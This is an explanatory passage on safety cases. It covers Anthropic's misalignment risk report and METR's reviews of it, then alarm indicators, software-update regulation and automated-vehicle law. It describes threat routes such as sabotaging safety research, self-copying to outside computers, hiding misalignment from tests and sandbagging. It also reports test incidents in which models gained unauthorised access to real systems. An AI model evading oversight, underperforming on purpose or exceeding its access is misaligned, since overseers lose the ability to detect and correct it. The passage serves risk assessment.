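Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest public attempt at such an argument so far. One part concerns misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This part covers Anthropic's most capable models as of 15 July, including one that only its staff could use, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

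The argument considers eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research or copying itself to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, explains how Anthropic divides the risk. In simplified form:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Anthropic has seen it, but expects little catastrophic harm from it | Low |
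| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Low expected harm | Low |
| Unknown, and present nearly everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat low |

Two further claims cover whatever the table leaves out: that the eight routes are a sufficient list, and that nobody is likely to have planted misalignment on purpose.

Most of these judgements depend on the claim Anthropic puts first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could misbehave without the company's checks revealing it, so finding no serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if models cannot hide it.

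An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose researchers start with a 20 per cent suspicion that a model is seriously misaligned, and their tests would expose it 95 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

If the model could avoid detection half the time, the same clean result would leave the probability at 11 per cent. Safeguards would also be less likely to stop such a model, because many rely on somebody noticing. One false assumption could therefore make two columns of the table wrong at once. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities first among the report's limitations. It also warns that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

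Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long and complicated plan unnoticed is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it is trying to do. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious even though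 they agreed with the conclusion, because if Anthropic would have reported a low risk whether the risk was low or moderate, its report is very little evidence that the risk was low.

Anthropic does change its risk rating in response to some evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, however, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company concedes one criticism after another without changing its conclusions.

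An argument from limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from that summer's models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. Both conclusions rested partly on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's models have become much more capable since then, and at some point the case will have to rest on the safeguards and the alignment evidence instead.

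### Turning assumptions into alarms

Every safety case rests on assumptions that could stop being true, so its owner needs to know which ones to watch. For each of these, engineers can choose an indicator to measure while the system is running and a trigger, the value at which somebody has to act. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, calls the indicators safety performance indicators and links each one to a claim in the safety case, so that a bad reading shows which part of the argument has failed.

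| What changes | Assumption at risk | Indicator | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Few dose questions concern children | Share of questions that mention a child | Above 2%: show only the leaflet's own text |
| Information | The pharmacy's leaflets are current | Daily comparison with the manufacturers' versions | Any mismatch: stop summarising that leaflet |
| Place | The underwater vehicle works in clear water | Cloudiness of the water | Above the tested level: postpone the mission |
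| Attackers | Novices need weeks to defeat an assistant's safeguards | Time that a red team needs | Below the stated limit: strengthen the safeguards or restrict access |
| Software | An update leaves dangerous situations unaffected | Results on a fixed set of hazard scenarios | Any new failure: withdraw the update |

The owner should decide in advance what the responses will be and who can order them, because a manager who first discusses the trigger on the day it is met will find reasons to wait.

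People easily forget to monitor an assumption that seems obviously true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. With very little effort, the testers could have checked for a connection by running a script before each test that tried to reach an outside address and stopped the test if it succeeded.

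Indicators can also stop being informative as models improve. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests, and the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

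By August Anthropic was using a different alarm, a doubling of the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. The company judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The wider study that included this review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. Whether that counts as the doubling depends on how much of the increase to credit to AI and how much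 AI was already helping in the earlier period. Careful readers can therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, which limits its use as an alarm.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

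Some assumptions have no trustworthy indicator. For example, a model that is good at hiding its abilities could deliberately do badly on a test of how well it hides them. For such assumptions, an expiry date and a wide margin are better protection than an alarm.

### When parents start asking

A change in users can make the pharmacy's summariser exceed a stated limit even if the software stays the same. The safety case covers adults, and the pharmacy has promised that no more than 0.05 per cent of answers about doses will be wrong. It can claim from its logs that the error rate for adult questions is below 0.03 per cent.

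Children's doses are harder, because a leaflet often gives several, by age or weight. Suppose the summariser picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time. The guard that compares each number with the leaflet won't notice, because the wrong dose is in the leaflet too. If c is the share of questions about children, the error rate is at most

0.03% × (1 − c) + 1% × c

which reaches 0.05 per cent when c is about 2 per cent.

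At first, five of the pharmacy's 500 daily dose questions (1 per cent) concern children. Then a parents' website recommends the service, and the number rises to 50 a day. The error rate could now be 0.127 per cent, two and a half times the limit. A robustness test with misspelled questions about adult doses would give the same score as before. The harm probably grows faster than the error rate, because the same overdose tends to be more dangerous for a small child than for an adult.

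If customers reported one wrong answer in 20 and the pharmacy waited for complaints, the first would arrive after about a month on average. By then, around 16 parents would have seen a wrong dose for their child. The count of questions, in contrast, changes on the first day.

If the alarm were set to go off at ten questions about children in a day, which is 2 per cent of 500, it would go off by chance about once a month, and staff would learn to ignore it. An alarm set at a running total of 70 over seven days would almost never go off by chance. It would still catch the jump on the first day, when the total would rise from 35 to 80. The pharmacy could then show parents the leaflet's own table until it had tested the summariser on children's doses and added them to the safety case.

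### Rules for updates

Regulators have to decide which changes need new approval. Makers will put off useful repairs if every change needs it, but if no change does, the system in use will gradually become different from the one that was approved.

In the US, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again.

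European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing software updates, and must check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension of the approval or a new one. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator normally acts after a defect appears.

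| | US medical devices | European vehicles | US vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether an update matters | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Update that affects safety | New clearance, unless an accepted plan covers it | Extended or new approval | No approval needed |
| Main protection | The FDA reviews the test method in advance | The authority reviews the change when it comes | Recalls |

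The device rule has both sides agree on the tests before anybody knows the results, which is an advantage, but a plan can still be too permissive. For example, a plan for a program that looks for tumours in scans might allow any retrained version that passes a set test. If a version below the standard has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the maker trains 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans for each. It would also compare every version with the original, so that small losses could not accumulate.

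All three systems rely on the maker to recognise which updates matter. The Waymo release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses had changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. An engineer could easily have classed that change as an ordinary improvement. Rerunning a fixed set of dangerous situations after every update would have been a better safeguard than judging whether each update was important.

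AI developers usually produce a new assessment when they release a new model, which misses changes before or between releases. In August, for example, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of its most capable model, which was not available to the public. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considers it more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than one model at its public release. The intervals would have to be short because reporting and review add further delay. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared more than three months later.

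### A laboratory on the road

Relying on monitoring after release puts other people at risk, because the evidence that a safety case was wrong may be somebody's injury. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European vehicle law now depends on such evidence. The article is about Regulation 2022/1426, the first European rules for approving automated driving systems. Regulators cannot fully inspect how these systems behave, partly because some behaviour appears only when a car meets other people on an open road.

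Eriksson identifies three ways the regulation responds. It restricts each system to stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather. It tests how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios instead of examining how each component works. It also relies more on road tests and on surveillance after sale, so there is no longer a clear line between testing a vehicle and using it. In Eriksson's view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on the road, and the public have become subjects in an open-ended experiment.

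Some errors in a safety case are unavoidable, because no vehicle manufacturer can drive far enough before sale to measure a low death rate. New medicines have the same problem, since their rarest side effects appear only after millions of people have taken them.

Comparing a fleet's use on public roads with a drug trial suggests which protections are missing. In a drug trial, participants know they are taking part and can refuse, an independent board can stop the trial early, and the researchers are expected to publish the results. Regulators cannot sensibly ask each pedestrian for consent, but they could provide the other two protections. They could set in advance the injury rate at which a fleet must leave the road, give that decision to somebody outside the company and the approving authority, and publish the mileage and crashes. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system fell short of this,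 since its comparison was not published and "relevant incidents" was not defined.
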